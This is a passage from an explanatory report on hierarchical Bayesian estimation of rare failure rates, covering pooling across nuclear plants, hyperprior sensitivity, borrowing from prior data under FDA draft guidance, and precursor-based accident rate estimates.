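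The first term inside the integral is the gamma posterior derived above for given values of α and β. The second term measures how plausible those values are, given the data from all the systems.

Kaplan's discrete version, which sums over a finite list of possible populations, shows how the averaging works. The example below uses three gamma curves instead of his lognormal ones, but the steps are the same. All three populations have the same average rate as the best fit to the offsite power data, but they differ in how much the rate varies between sources. They have equal prior probabilities.

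| Population | Likelihood relative to best fit | Posterior probability | Estimate for 0 in 26.32 years | Estimate for 1 in 3.944 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sources nearly alike (α = 21, β = 230) | 0.38 | 28% | 0.082 | 0.094 |
| Best fit (α = 2.1, β = 23) | 1 | 72% | 0.043 | 0.12 |
| Sources very different (α = 0.21, β = 2.3) | 0.0008 | 0.06% | 0.007 | 0.19 |
| Average, weighted by posterior probability | | | 0.053 | 0.11 |

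The likelihood column compares how probable the 23 records are under each population. The data rule out the population with very different sources but leave the one with nearly identical sources plausible. In that population, the clean record would lower the clean source's estimate much less, so the averaged estimate for that source is about a quarter higher than the empirical Bayes figure. A real analysis would use a much longer list of populations and let the average rate vary too.

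Kelly and Atwood ran the full model on the same data, with hyperpriors wide enough to have little influence. It gave the population an average rate of 0.09 per year and a 90% interval from 0.02 to 0.20, the same as empirical Bayes. They warn that the two methods do not always agree this closely, and that the full model's intervals tend to be wider because it includes more of the uncertainty. Their comparison covers only the population as a whole, and the clean source shows that an individual estimate can shift noticeably even when the population curve does not.

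The full model requires the analyst to choose a hyperprior, and that choice still matters when the records are long. Bunea and colleagues explain that as exposure grows, the analyst learns each plant's rate more precisely but still has the same number of plants from which to infer the population. They conclude that with around ten plants, the data will never swamp the hyperprior.

### When the computation gets stuck

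Programs such as WinBUGS do the averaging by random sampling. The program moves through possible values of α and β in a long chain of steps, visiting each region roughly in proportion to its posterior probability. The analyst starts two or more chains from different points and checks that they settle over the same range of values, which is called convergence. Until they do, the output depends on where the chains started.

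Kelly and Atwood's first attempt failed this check. They started two chains near the best-fitting values, but the chains had not mixed after 100,000 steps, and their estimates still differed significantly after more than a million steps.

The table of three populations shows the cause. Multiplying both α and β by ten leaves the average rate unchanged and lowers the likelihood only to 38% of its maximum. The data constrain the ratio of α to β much more tightly than their separate sizes, so the plausible values lie along a narrow diagonal ridge. The correlation between the two parameters was 0.98. A sampler that changes α while holding β fixed can take only tiny steps without leaving the ridge, so it needs an extremely long time to move from one end to the other.

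Kelly and Atwood fixed the problem by describing the same gamma distribution with its average, α/β, and its coefficient of variation, 1/√α, instead of α and β. The estimate of one depends little on the value of the other, so the ridge disappears. The chains then converged within about 2,000 steps. To be safe, they discarded the first 10,000 steps and based their estimates on another 100,000.

The ridge also affects analysts who don't use random sampling. When Bunea and colleagues checked the calculations behind ZEDB, a German database of nuclear plant reliability, they had to restrict α and β to a finite rectangle before they could integrate. Their choice of rectangle affected the answer. With a gamma model and a group of three plants that had one failure between them, their lower 5% limit on a plant's rate was less than a third of ZEDB's. For a group of twelve plants, their upper 95% limit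 was 1.6 times ZEDB's.

The likelihood has a maximum for both datasets, contrary to Bunea and colleagues' stronger claim that it has only a ridge. Kelly and Atwood found the maximum for the offsite power data. The maximum for the twelve-plant data is near α = 1 and β = 15,000 hours, outside the rectangle Bunea and colleagues used, which stopped at β = 5,000 hours. Their practical warning still holds, and anyone reviewing a full hierarchical estimate should ask to see the convergence checks for every parameter, or the effect of widening the integration range.

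### A system in the group and a system outside it

A fitted model can estimate how often a particular source in the group loses power, using that source's own record. This is easy to confuse with the estimate for a new source that has no record yet. If the analyst judges the new source exchangeable with the 23 in the group, its rate is another draw from the population, with an average of 0.09 per year and a 90% interval from 0.02 to 0.20.

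Another century of operation at the clean plant would let us estimate that plant's rate quite precisely. But as Martz and Waller warned, it would do little to improve the forecast for a new plant, whose rate could still fall anywhere in the population.

The forecast of actual losses also has to allow for the spread in rates between sources. Over its first ten years, a new source drawn from the fitted population has a 47% chance of no losses and a 9% chance of three or more. If every source had a rate of exactly 0.091 per year, those chances would be 40% and 6.5%. Ignoring the spread therefore underestimates the chance of both very good and very bad records.

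US nuclear analysts can use already published versions of many of these population distributions. Idaho National Laboratory's *Industry Average Parameter Estimates* provides gamma distributions for rates and beta distributions for failures on demand. An analyst can use one unchanged for a plant with no record, or update it with the plant's own record if there is one. *Bayesian Analysis of Piping Leak Frequency Using OECD/NEA Data* (2010) builds such a distribution for pipe leaks at US plants, then updates it for a particular plant.

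### How well pooled estimates predict later failures

The derivation shows that pooling is right if the model is right. In *Performance of Empirical Bayes Estimation Techniques Used in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Gribok, Agarwal and Yadav (2018) tested whether it helps with real equipment, using failure records for five kinds of component at US nuclear plants. They used nine methods to estimate each plant's failure rate from the data for 1998 to 2000, then compared the estimates with the plant's raw rate over 2001 to 2015.

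A James-Stein estimator, complete pooling, and a nonparametric form of empirical Bayes had the lowest total error across plants, sometimes about half that of using each plant's own record. Nonparametric empirical Bayes infers the population distribution from the observed counts without assuming that it has a gamma shape. Standard uninformative priors applied to one plant's data alone gave the worst results.

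Two of these findings raise doubts about the gamma-Poisson model. The parametric empirical Bayes methods, which assume a gamma population, ranked in the middle, alongside the plants' own raw rates. Complete pooling did very well, even though a chi-square test had firmly rejected a single rate for all the plants. The pump data suggest that such a crude method could do well because failures were scarce. Gribok and colleagues were estimating rates for nearly a hundred plants from 55 pump failures in 9.3 million running hours. With about half a failure per plant, an analyst can have strong evidence that the plants differ but still be unable to tell which are worse.

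Nonparametric empirical Bayes had lower total error than the raw rates, but for some plants the raw rate predicted the later period better. The table counts those plants.

| Component | Plants | Plants where the own raw rate did better |
|---|---|---|
| Accumulators | 34 | 13 (38%) |
| Air handling units | 34 | 14 (41%) |
| Chillers | 22 | 3 (14%) |
| Motor-driven compressors | 29 | 12 (41%) |
| Motor-driven pumps | 99 | 33 (33%) |

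A third of plants is a lot, but in many of them the raw rate's advantage probably means less than it seems to. According to a slide that Gribok and colleagues presented with the paper, there were 38 such plants for pumps, and only 13 of them had a failure rate above zero. If a plant had no pump failures in either period, its raw rate of zero predicts the later period perfectly and no pooled estimate can beat it, even though its pumps could still fail.

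The "true" rates in the comparison also partly reflect chance, because the later period had 168 pump failures, fewer than two per plant on average. The industry-wide pump failure rate fell from 5.9 to 3.3 per million hours between the two periods, which favoured any method whose estimates happened to be low. Because performance had kept improving, Idaho National Laboratory based its 2020 update of the industry averages on the most recent 15 years of data, rather than on all data since 1998, as it had before.

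In the 1980s, researchers at the University of Texas and the Idaho laboratory developed a shrinkage estimator for nuclear reliability data, described in *Application of Stein and related parametric empirical Bayes estimators*. They also found that its total error across systems could be significantly lower than that of separate estimates. The journal version of the 2018 study, *Performance of empirical Bayes estimation techniques used in probabilistic risk assessment* (2020), added simulated data. Here too, nonparametric empirical Bayes could achieve a smaller total squared error but was not guaranteed to improve the estimate for each plant.

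Someone responsible for the whole fleet can accept that trade-off, and Gribok and colleagues recommend pooling in that case. For a single plant, they advise looking at all the available methods, because nobody can tell in advance which plants' estimates pooling will make worse. They add that pooling can badly distort the estimate for a plant with an unusually high failure rate.

The pooled estimate is still the better default when the analyst knows nothing that sets the plant apart. It was closer than the plant's own record in about two cases out of three, even on a test that rewarded estimates of zero. Any reason to depart from it has to come from knowledge about the plant, such as an old pump design or a poor maintenance history, which the analyst can add as a covariate. An analyst reporting on one system should also print its raw rate and its weight next to the pooled estimate. For the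 offsite power source with five losses, a reader would then see that pooling had lowered the rate from 0.23 to 0.16, and could ask whether anyone knows why that plant's grid connection should be worse than most.

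## Choosing priors and measuring how much they decide

Even with 23 sources, the offsite power data could not rule out that the sources were nearly identical, so a smaller group provides very little information about the between-system spread. With three or five systems, the hyperprior on the spread largely determines the estimates.

No assumed spread of failure rates across systems is cautious for every system. A small spread pulls the estimate for a system with a high failure rate down towards the average. A large spread leaves a system that has had few failures by luck with an estimate close to zero, and makes very high failure rates more plausible for a new system. An analyst who wants to be cautious must therefore decide which system the estimate is for.

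### Priors on the spread

Nuclear analysts and the US drug regulator both cite the advice in Gelman's *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models* (2006). Gelman worked with groups whose true values follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. For failure rates, the usual equivalent is a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of each system's rate is normally distributed.

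An analyst with no opinion about σ cannot get a valid estimate by giving every order of magnitude the same prior probability, as Gelman explains. Under this prior, σ is as likely to lie between 0.001 and 0.01 as between 0.1 and 1. Data can never rule out a spread of exactly zero, so the likelihood levels off at a positive value as σ shrinks. There are infinitely many orders of magnitude between 0.1 and zero, all with about the same likelihood, so their total posterior probability is infinite. Statisticians call such a posterior improper.

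Using an inverse-gamma prior on σ² comes close to the same mistake. The examples for BUGS, the software family that includes WinBUGS, used this prior with both parameters set to 0.001. Gelman tried it on a study of coaching for a US university entrance exam at eight schools. With a uniform prior on σ, the data mostly supported spreads below 20 points. With inverse-gamma priors, the posterior for σ was concentrated near zero, and the schools' estimates moved closer together than the data justified.

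Gelman recommends starting with a uniform prior on σ when there are about five or more groups. With fewer groups, the estimated spread tends to be too large. When he kept only three of the eight schools, the posterior had a long tail of unreasonably large spreads, which would have caused too little pooling. He replaced the uniform prior with a half-Cauchy, a curve that peaks at zero and falls away slowly, and set its scale to 25 points, a little above the spread he expected. This removed much of the unrealistic tail.

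Later work has mostly supported moving away from the inverse-gamma. In *On the Half-Cauchy Prior for a Global Scale Parameter*, Polson and Scott (2012) argued for the half-Cauchy as the default when a proper prior is needed. Simulations in *Selection of inverse gamma and half-t priors for hierarchical models* (2021) compared the inverse-gamma with half-t priors, which include the half-Cauchy. The half-t priors usually gave less biased estimates of the spread, but the inverse-gamma priors generally gave shorter intervals with similar coverage.

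Advice on Gelman's blog has since moved towards tighter priors. A 2018 post there, *How about zero-excluding priors for hierarchical variance parameters to improve computation*, favours the unit half-normal, the positive half of a standard bell curve. It also describes priors that keep the most probable value of σ away from zero. These are useful in empirical Bayes, where the best-fitting spread for a small group can be exactly zero, which would lead the analyst to pool completely by accident.

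A hyperprior on σ is easier to judge when it is expressed in terms of failure rates. If failure rates are lognormally distributed, a system at the 95th percentile fails e^(3.29σ) times as often as one at the 5th. The table shows what three hyperpriors imply about that ratio before any data.

| Hyperprior on σ | Median ratio | Chance that the ratio exceeds 100 | Chance that it exceeds 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
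| Half-normal, scale 1 | 9 | 16% | 0.003% |
| Half-Cauchy, scale 1 | 27 | 40% | 15% |
| Uniform from 0 to 5 | 3,700 | 72% | 16% |

For pumps, the uniform hyperprior assigns a one-in-six prior probability to bad pumps failing a million times as often as good ones, even though it looks neutral. With 20 systems and plenty of failures, this hardly matters because the data outweigh the hyperprior. With four systems, the analyst should choose the scale from engineering knowledge and report the implied ratio of bad to good failure rates.

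### When the mean depends on the hyperprior

Kelly and Atwood reanalysed the failure data on digital instrumentation and control equipment using three combinations of population model and hyperprior. The equipment's failure rates differ enormously. The table omits the unit because only the comparison between rows matters here.

| Population model | Mean | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile |
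|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma, wide hyperpriors | 0.09 | 0.00000007 | 0.011 | 0.43 |
| Lognormal, σ between 1 and 3.5 | 0.29 | 0.00009 | 0.007 | 0.49 |
| Lognormal, σ between 0 and 5 | 1.1 | 0.00006 | 0.007 | 0.55 |

The median stays near 0.01 and the 95th percentile near 0.5, but the mean rises twelvefold. In the last row the mean is twice the 95th percentile, so more than 95% of the equipment would have a below-average failure rate.

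The cause is the formula for the mean of a lognormal distribution:

mean = e^(μ + σ²/2), median = e^μ

With a median of 0.007, the mean is 0.16 if σ is 2.5, 0.63 if σ is 3, and 21 if σ is 4. A 1% posterior probability that σ is near 4 therefore adds about 0.2 to the overall mean but barely changes the median and the 95th percentile. The narrow hyperprior excluded values of σ above 3.5. It came from an earlier analysis, which had based the limits on the data. Kelly and Atwood plotted the posterior for σ and found that the limit cut off its upper tail. They advise against basing a hyperprior on the observed data.

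The gamma model has the opposite fault. It can fit rates that vary this much only by giving many items implausibly low failure rates, with one in twenty failing less than a millionth as often as the average. Kelly and Atwood think this makes its mean too low.

Widening the hyperprior further, to a half-Cauchy on σ with no upper limit, makes the mean of the lognormal population infinite, however many systems the analyst has observed. This happens because the factor e^(σ²/2) grows faster than the posterior probability shrinks as σ increases. A sampling program will still print a finite number, the average of its random draws, but that number will jump between runs. The problem affects forecasts for systems without a record. Once a system has some exposure, its record rules out absurdly high rates.

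This matters when a regulator states a risk criterion as a mean. If the mean rate for a new item had to be below 0.5, the same data would lead the equipment to pass under the first two models in the table and fail under the third. Kelly and Atwood suggest that the median may be more representative when rates vary this much. The median describes a typical item better, but it is stable because it doesn't depend on how high the rates of the worst items are, and those items cause most of the failures. In a lognormal population with σ = 2.6, which roughly matches the medians and 95th percentiles in the lognormal rows, the worst 5% of items account for about 83% of expected failures.

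A percentile is a better basis for the criterion because requiring at least 95% probability that the rate is below 0.6 gives the same result under all three models. This requirement doesn't limit how high the rate could be in the remaining 5%, so the analyst should also report the mean, the hyperprior used to calculate it and the physical reasons for any upper limit on σ.

Most groups are less sensitive to the choice of prior. For the offsite power data, Kelly and Atwood's lognormal model with σ between 0 and 5 gave a mean of 0.10 losses per year and a 90% interval from 0.02 to 0.24. The gamma model gave similar results.

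### "Non-informative" hyperpriors

Analysts who don't want to defend an opinion about the population often choose a hyperprior by a formal rule that is supposed to express ignorance. Roger Cooke and his colleagues at Delft have criticised this practice in two-stage models, which is what the nuclear field calls hierarchical models of failure rates. Bunea, Cooke and colleagues warn that an improper hyperprior can remain improper after it is updated with data.

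Pörn's hyperprior is proportional to 1/v, where v is the coefficient of variation of the rates. It gives every order of magnitude of v the same prior probability, so it fails for the reason Gelman gives. The lognormal hyperprior in the German ZEDB database, proportional to 1/σ², also has infinite mass near zero, so in principle its results depend on the smallest σ the program includes.

Jeffreys' rule, a standard method for constructing non-informative priors, can also give different results depending on which parameters it is applied to. Bunea and colleagues applied it to four pairs of parameters describing the lognormal population. For three plants with one failure between them, the upper 95% limit on a plant's rate ranged from 0.8 to 2.5 failures per 10,000 hours. For twelve plants with 18 failures, it ranged only from 1.0 to 1.2.

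A prior that expresses ignorance about one quantity implies an opinion about another. For example, a uniform prior on a failure probability between 0 and 1 implies a 90% chance that the system fails on more than one task in ten, even though the prior seems to favour no value. In its draft guidance, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks trial designers to work out what their prior implies about any transformed quantity they care about.

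Bunea, Cooke and colleagues (2003) also proposed an alternative with a more visible prior, in *A non-parametric two-stage Bayesian model using Dirichlet distribution*. They divide the possible failure rates into a few ranges and give each range a number of "equivalent observations", as though the analyst had already seen that many plants in it. They recommend no more than about four ranges for 10 to 15 plants, so that the data can eventually outweigh the hyperprior.

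In one test, five plants each had five failures in 1,000 hours, and the plant of interest had none in the same time. The new model estimated 1.4 failures per 1,000 hours for the plant with no failures, while Vaurio's empirical Bayes method estimated 0.58. The new model still requires judgement, because its results depend somewhat on where the analyst draws the boundaries between ranges, but a reviewer can at least see where that judgement was used.

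### No failures anywhere

Suppose five systems each complete 1,000 tasks without a failure. With complete pooling, the Jeffreys prior gives an estimated failure probability of 0.5/5,001, or about 1 in 10,000. If the analyst treats the systems separately, the estimate for each is 0.5/1,001, or about 5 in 10,000.

No failures were observed, so the only failures in either calculation come from the Jeffreys prior, which adds half a failure each time the analyst uses it. The analyst uses it once under complete pooling, which gives half a failure in 5,000 tasks, and five times in separate analyses, which gives two and a half failures in the same 5,000 tasks. A hierarchical model can give either figure or anything in between, depending on its hyperprior.

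The data can't resolve this because they contain almost no information about the spread. The table uses the gamma-Poisson model to show how likely five records with no failures are for different populations.

| Average failure rate in the population | Systems identical | Systems differ (α = 1) | Systems differ greatly (α = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 61% | 62% | 71% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.7% | 3% | 30% |
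| 1 in 100 | practically 0 | 0.0006% | 10% |

If the average failure rate is 1 in 10,000, the five clean records are about equally likely however much the systems' rates vary. The records are strong evidence against an average of 1 in 100 only if the systems have fairly similar rates. If the rates vary greatly, most systems hardly ever fail and a few fail nearly always, so five clean records may only mean that the sample included none of the bad systems.

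The spread therefore matters most for a sixth system that has not yet run. Suppose the analyst gives the population's average a Jeffreys-type prior, with density proportional to one over its square root. Each of the original five systems then gets an estimate of 1 in 10,000 for any α above 0.1, because the prior contributes half a failure to the whole group. The mean forecast for the sixth system is 1 in 10,000 if all systems are identical, 1.4 in 10,000 if α is 1, 2.5 if α is 0.5 and 4 if α is 0.4. In the gamma-Poisson model, it becomes infinite at α = 0.3. Real equipment can vary this much, since Kelly and Atwood's digital equipment had an α of about 0.24.

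An analyst in this position should report the answers at both extremes instead of one number between them. The rule of three (three divided by exposure) gives a 95% upper limit of 6 in 10,000 if the systems are identical, and 30 in 10,000 if each system's rate must be estimated from its own record alone. Narrowing that range requires outside evidence, such as how much failure rates vary within a similar group of systems that has had failures.

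### How much data a prior is worth

The effective sample size of a prior is the amount of real data that would carry as much weight as the prior. *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (Ji, 2026) gives it as *a* + *b* observations for a Beta(*a*, *b*) prior. For a gamma prior with rate β, it is β units of exposure.

By this measure, the fitted population for offsite power is equivalent to 23 years of operating data for a new source, although it summarises about 332 years from the 23 existing sources. The figure is so much smaller because the sources differ. If they were nearly alike, with β = 230, the same records would be equivalent to 230 years. A hyperprior on the spread is therefore also an assumption about how much the group's data should count when estimating the rate for a new source.

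Effective sample size can mislead when failures are rare. The Jeffreys prior has an effective sample size of one task, which is negligible beside 1,000 real tasks, but when no failures are observed it supplies the whole numerator of the estimated failure rate. Analysts should therefore report how many failures a prior is equivalent to, as well as how much exposure. There are also several definitions of effective sample size that give different answers, so analysts should state which one they use. The FDA recommends calculating it over the whole plausible range of outcomes and reporting the average and the maximum.

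### Discounting less relevant data

Sometimes an analyst has one block of older or less relevant data and wants to use it at less than full strength. A power prior does this by raising the likelihood of the old data to a power *w* between 0 and 1, so that each old observation counts as a fraction *w* of a new one. Starting from the Jeffreys prior, with r₀ failures in n₀ old trials and x failures in n new ones, the estimate is

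(0.5 + w·r₀ + x) / (1 + w·n₀ + n)

The FAA's data on new rocket operators, with 19 failures in 67 flights, can serve as the old data. Suppose a new rocket then flies ten times without a failure.

| Weight on the 67 flights | Effective sample size of the prior | Estimate before the ten flights | Estimate after ten successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68 flights | 29% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 34.5 flights | 29% | 22% |
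| 0.1 | 7.7 flights | 31% | 14% |
| 0 | 1 flight | 50% | 4.5% |

At full weight, the old flights dominate the estimate, and ten successes make little difference. At a weight of 0.1, the prior counts as fewer flights than the rocket has made, and the estimate falls by more than half. The method is easy to apply and explain, but it doesn't give the analyst a way to calculate the right weight. The FDA suggests that structured interviews with experts can help. The weight also stays the same however badly the old data fit the new system.

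A robust mixture prior combines a prior based on the old data with a vague one, and the analyst gives each a starting probability. Bayes' theorem then shifts probability towards whichever prior better predicted the new data. If the full-weight prior and the Jeffreys prior each start at 50%, ten successful flights reduce the probability of the full-weight prior to 20% and give an estimated failure rate of 9%. If three of the ten flights had failed, the probability of the full-weight prior would have risen to 79%.

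The starting probability is still a judgement. If the analyst had begun with 80% on the old data, the estimate after ten successes would be 15% instead of 9%.

A lucky run of results can also distort the estimate from a mixture. A rocket with a true failure probability of 28% has about a 4% chance of ten straight successes, after which the analyst would discard most of the evidence that it is dangerous. The analyst can guard against this by replacing the vague prior with one that favours moderately high failure rates. This resembles the sceptical priors in the FDA's guidance, which allow for doubt about very large drug benefits.

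### Letting a system leave the group

The mixture idea also works inside a hierarchical model. The analyst assigns each system some probability of belonging to the common population and puts the remaining probability on a separate, vaguer prior. A system that behaves unlike the rest then borrows less from them.

The population fitted to the offsite power data has α = 2.1 and β = 23. A hypothetical new source with 15 losses in 20 years has a raw rate of 0.75 per year. Ordinary partial pooling estimates 17.1/43, or 0.40, which understates the rate of a very bad grid connection by almost half. If the analyst allows a 10% chance that the source does not belong to this population, and in that case uses a gamma prior equivalent to half a loss in one year, the record is about 270 times as probable under this vaguer prior. The probability that the source belongs then drops from 90% to 3%, and its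 estimated rate rises to 0.73.

Good records give much less evidence than bad ones about whether a source belongs to the population. The chance of no losses in 26.32 years is 20% for a source from the population and 19% under the vaguer prior, so a clean record of that length leaves the probability of belonging at 90%. When failures are rare, a system's record can quickly show that it is worse than its group, but it takes a very long record to show that it is better. This is useful in a safety argument, because a short lucky run counts for little. The ten rocket flights had more effect only because the group failed on more than one flight in four.

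The FDA's guidance describes other adaptive methods, including commensurate priors and elastic priors, which reduce borrowing as the old and new data diverge. The analyst must choose how to measure the divergence and how quickly borrowing should fall. The agency notes that the flexibility of elastic priors can make a particular choice hard to justify. A small group with few failures seldom provides enough data to show that one such rule is better than another, and a simple mixture prior is easier for a reviewer to check.

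### A sensitivity procedure

The FDA's guidance covers clinical trials, but its advice on borrowing from outside data applies equally well to failure rates. The FDA announced the draft on 12 January 2026, and Clinical Leader's trade newsletter *FDA's Draft Guidance On Bayesian Methods* (2026) still described it as a draft on 5 June. The guidance is not binding, but the agency has accepted borrowing in practice. The main trial of Rebyota, a treatment for recurrent gut infections that the FDA approved in 2022, formally incorporated data from an earlier trial.

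The FDA expects the applicant to justify the relevance of its sources by reviewing all the available evidence, including unfavourable evidence, and describing each source it used or excluded and why. Relevance depends on how recent the data are, whether both sources measured the same outcome in the same way, and what has changed since. For failure rates, these considerations justify the choice of comparison group, and the applicant should present them before anyone discusses weights.

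**The applicant should fix the prior in advance**, along with the rules for finding and selecting sources. The FDA adds that it can help to decide how much to borrow before seeing the results of the borrowed trials. That is rarely possible with well-known accidents. Gelman treats vague priors as provisional. In his view, if the posterior makes no sense, the analyst has left out some knowledge and should revise the prior. That is good advice for research, but in a safety argument it allows an applicant to keep revising until the estimate is acceptable. The analyst can do most of this checking beforehand by simulating failure rates from the prior and asking engineers whether they look plausible. If the prior still needs revising later, the report should show the results under both priors.

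**Analysts should report the prior's effective sample size.** The FDA suggests comparing it with the amount of new data the trial will collect. In the rocket example, a full-weight prior worth 68 flights would outweigh ten new flights almost seven to one. Analysts should also check whether the prior would meet the criterion by itself. In an FDA example, a children's trial borrows data from adult trials. Without discounting, the adult results alone would usually be enough for success, and the children's results would often make no difference.

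**Simulating prior-data conflict.** Prior-data conflict occurs when the observed data are very unlikely under the prior. The FDA wants applicants to explore its effects at the design stage by varying the assumed truth over a wide range. Ten rocket flights can produce only eleven possible failure counts, so the average estimates in the table are calculated exactly rather than simulated.

| True failure probability | Full weight | Weight 0.1 | Equal mixture | Rocket's own record only |
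|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 26% | 16% | 14% | 9% |
| 28% | 29% | 29% | 29% | 30% |
| 50% | 31% | 42% | 43% | 50% |

All four methods work well if the rocket resembles its group. The bottom row should worry a regulator most, because the full-weight method's estimate of the failure probability would average 31% for a rocket that fails half the time. Discounting removes more than half of that error.

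After the flights, the analyst can directly measure how much the results conflict with the prior. Under the full-weight prior, the chance of ten successes in a row was 4.3%. That is low enough to question whether this rocket belongs with the others, though luck could also explain it.

The FDA asks for results under a range of reasonable priors, including different amounts of borrowing. In the rocket example, the estimate after ten successes ranges from 25% with full weight on the borrowed data to 4.5% with no borrowing. Reducing the weight only lowers the estimate here, so the analyst also needs a more pessimistic prior. If the relevant group is the FAA's "high" subgroup, with 10 failures in 14 flights, the estimate is 42%.

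The reviewer can then compare the whole range with the decision threshold. The rocket would pass a 50% threshold under all of these priors. With a 10% threshold, the result would depend on how relevant the older flights are, which ten successes can't establish. Counting from its first flight, the rocket would need 127 straight successes to bring the estimate down to 10% if the older flights had full weight, but only 17 if they had a weight of 0.1.

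## Adding near misses and other precursor events

When a group of systems has never failed, its estimated failure rate depends almost entirely on the prior. But most serious accidents happen only after several safeguards fail, and there are also records of events in which only some of them failed. A precursor is a less severe event on the path to the rare failure, such as a near miss or the loss of one safeguard. Precursors are much more common than accidents, so an analyst can often estimate the probabilities of the early steps from data and rely on judgement only for the last one.

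### Splitting an accident into a chain

The chain starts with an initiating event that puts the system in danger. It continues through barriers that must all fail before an accident happens. If initiating events occur at a rate λ and there are k barriers, then

accident rate = λ × p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

Each p is a conditional probability. For example, p₂ is the probability that barrier 2 fails given that the initiating event has happened and barrier 1 has failed. This can be much higher than barrier 2's failure probability in a routine test.

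For a nuclear plant, losing offsite power is an initiating event and the emergency generator is a barrier. The plant with no losses in 26.32 years had a pooled estimate of 0.043 losses per year. Suppose its only generator has started on all 200 attempts and has a pooled failure probability of 0.5%. Multiplying the loss rate by this probability gives about 0.0002 total losses of AC power per year, or one every 4,700 years. A rate this low could never have been estimated from the plant's own record of blackouts. The estimate assumes that the generator starts as reliably in a real blackout, perhaps during a storm, as it does in a test.

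Each link can have its own hierarchical model and its own comparison group. The model is usually gamma-Poisson for the initiating event and beta-binomial for each barrier. The plant's grid connection can be grouped with those of other plants, and its generator with similar generators, wherever they are. According to ICSI's *Initiating event frequency and availability of safety barriers* (2006), a French working group's report, safety cases for industrial plants often need estimates for both initiating events and barriers.

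### The last barrier has the least data

Suppose a fuel tank starts to overfill twice a year. Over 30 years, its alarm has failed in 3 of 60 such events. Each time it failed, an automatic valve shut off the flow, so the tank has never spilled. The table shows the estimate for each link under two common priors.

| Link | Record | Raw estimate | Jeffreys prior | Uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
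| Overfills per year | 60 in 30 years | 2 | 2.02 | 2.03 |
| Alarm fails | 3 in 60 | 5% | 5.7% | 6.5% |
| Valve fails | 0 in 3 | 0% | 12.5% | 20% |

The choice of prior hardly affects the overfill rate and has a small effect on the alarm's estimate, but the valve's estimate is 60% higher under the uniform prior than under the Jeffreys prior. If the alarm fails 5% of the time, as observed, the spill rate under the Jeffreys prior is 2 × 0.05 × 0.125 = 0.0125 a year, or one spill every 80 years. Under the uniform prior it is 2 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.02 a year, or one every 50 years.

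Using the chain improves the estimate very little here. An analyst who ignored it and applied the Jeffreys prior to 30 years without a spill would get 0.5/30, or 0.017 spills a year, which lies between the two answers. Three successes provide almost no information about the valve's failure probability, which has a 95% upper limit of 63%.

Outside data on the valve improves the estimate most. If records from similar valves at other sites justify a prior equivalent to 1 failure in 20 demands, the valve's estimated failure rate falls to 1/23, or 4.3%, and the spill rate falls to 0.0043 a year, or one every 230 years. Nearly all of that improvement depends on whether the other valves are comparable, so a reviewer should examine the choice of those valves most closely.

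A chain also makes it easy to lower an estimate without evidence. Suppose the analyst adds to the chain a containment wall that has never had to hold a spill. With no data, both priors give the wall a 50% chance of failing, which halves the estimated accident rate. Another untested barrier would halve it again. The analyst should leave such a barrier out of the calculation unless there is engineering evidence that it works.

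### Scoring near misses one at a time

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has run a precursor programme since 1979, the year of the Three Mile Island accident. *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* (Sattison, 2004) describes how analysts began by reading about 19,400 event reports and picking out 169 precursors from 1969 to 1979. They drew event trees for four initiating events, including the loss of offsite power. An event tree is a diagram that branches at each barrier according to whether it works. The analysts took the rates of initiating events from the plants' operating experience. For barrier failure rates, they compared observed failures with an estimate of how often tests and real events had called on the equipment. They also allowed for the chance that operators would recover the situation.

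The programme still ranks events by conditional core damage probability, the chance that such an event would go on to damage the reactor core. In 2024, plants filed 165 event reports, and analysts screened out 141 and examined the other 24, according to Hunter (2025) in *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*.

These probabilities can be turned into an accident rate. Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, add them up over all the observed precursors and divide by the exposure:

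accident rate ≈ (sum of conditional accident probabilities) / exposure

For the fuel tank, each of the three overfills with a failed alarm had a 12.5% chance of becoming a spill under the Jeffreys prior. Those chances add up to 0.375 expected spills in 30 years, or 0.0125 a year, which matches the estimate from the chain.

The sum counts the same risk twice if an analyst also treats the 57 overfills in which the alarm worked as near misses because the alarm could have failed. The three real alarm failures already account for the alarm's unreliability. Adding the 57 overfills, each scored at 5% × 12.5%, or about 0.6%, would almost double the total, to 0.73 expected spills. Wheatley and colleagues raise a similar objection to giving Three Mile Island a probability of 1, as the NRC did. The relief valve that stuck open there could have closed, so the same circumstances would not have damaged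 the core every time.

*Core damage frequency estimation using accident sequence precursor data*, from Los Alamos National Laboratory, examined how much this upward bias matters in practice by comparing the simple sum with three other estimators on reactor data for 1990 to 1993. The true rate of core damage is unknown, so the comparison could show how much the estimates differed but not which was closest to the true rate.

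### Oil spills and blowouts

Offshore drilling suits precursor methods because it has few disasters and many smaller incidents. In *Precursor-based hierarchical Bayesian approach for rare event frequency estimation*, Yang, Khan and Lye (2013) used the Deepwater Horizon disaster in the Gulf of Mexico as a case study. They combined sparse accident data with precursor data in a hierarchical model and compared it with a conventional Bayesian analysis of the same case.

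Their hierarchical estimate responded more to changes in the precursor data than the conventional one did. They count this as an advantage, and it can be, since a fixed prior may keep an estimate near its old value after conditions have changed. But a more sensitive estimate isn't necessarily more accurate, because it may be overreacting to a few lucky or unlucky months.

Khakzad, Khakzad and Khan (2014), in *Probabilistic risk assessment of major accidents*, studied blowouts, uncontrolled releases of oil or gas from a well, in the same region. Their data, from a variety of rigs, covered kicks (surges of fluid into the well), leaks, and failures of blowout preventers, the devices that should seal a well in an emergency. They built an event tree and used hierarchical models to obtain probability distributions for the failures along it. These distributions, rather than a single blowout rate,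 are the main result. Analysts of any similar rig can use them as priors and update them with that rig's own near misses.

Khakzad, Khan and Paltrinieri modelled accidents and near accidents together with a multinomial distribution, which generalises the binomial to more than two outcomes. If every kick ends in exactly one of several ways, each kick that becomes a blowout is one fewer that the crew controlled. Modelling the two counts separately would ignore that connection. The paper reports that the joint model outperformed conventional approaches on offshore blowouts.

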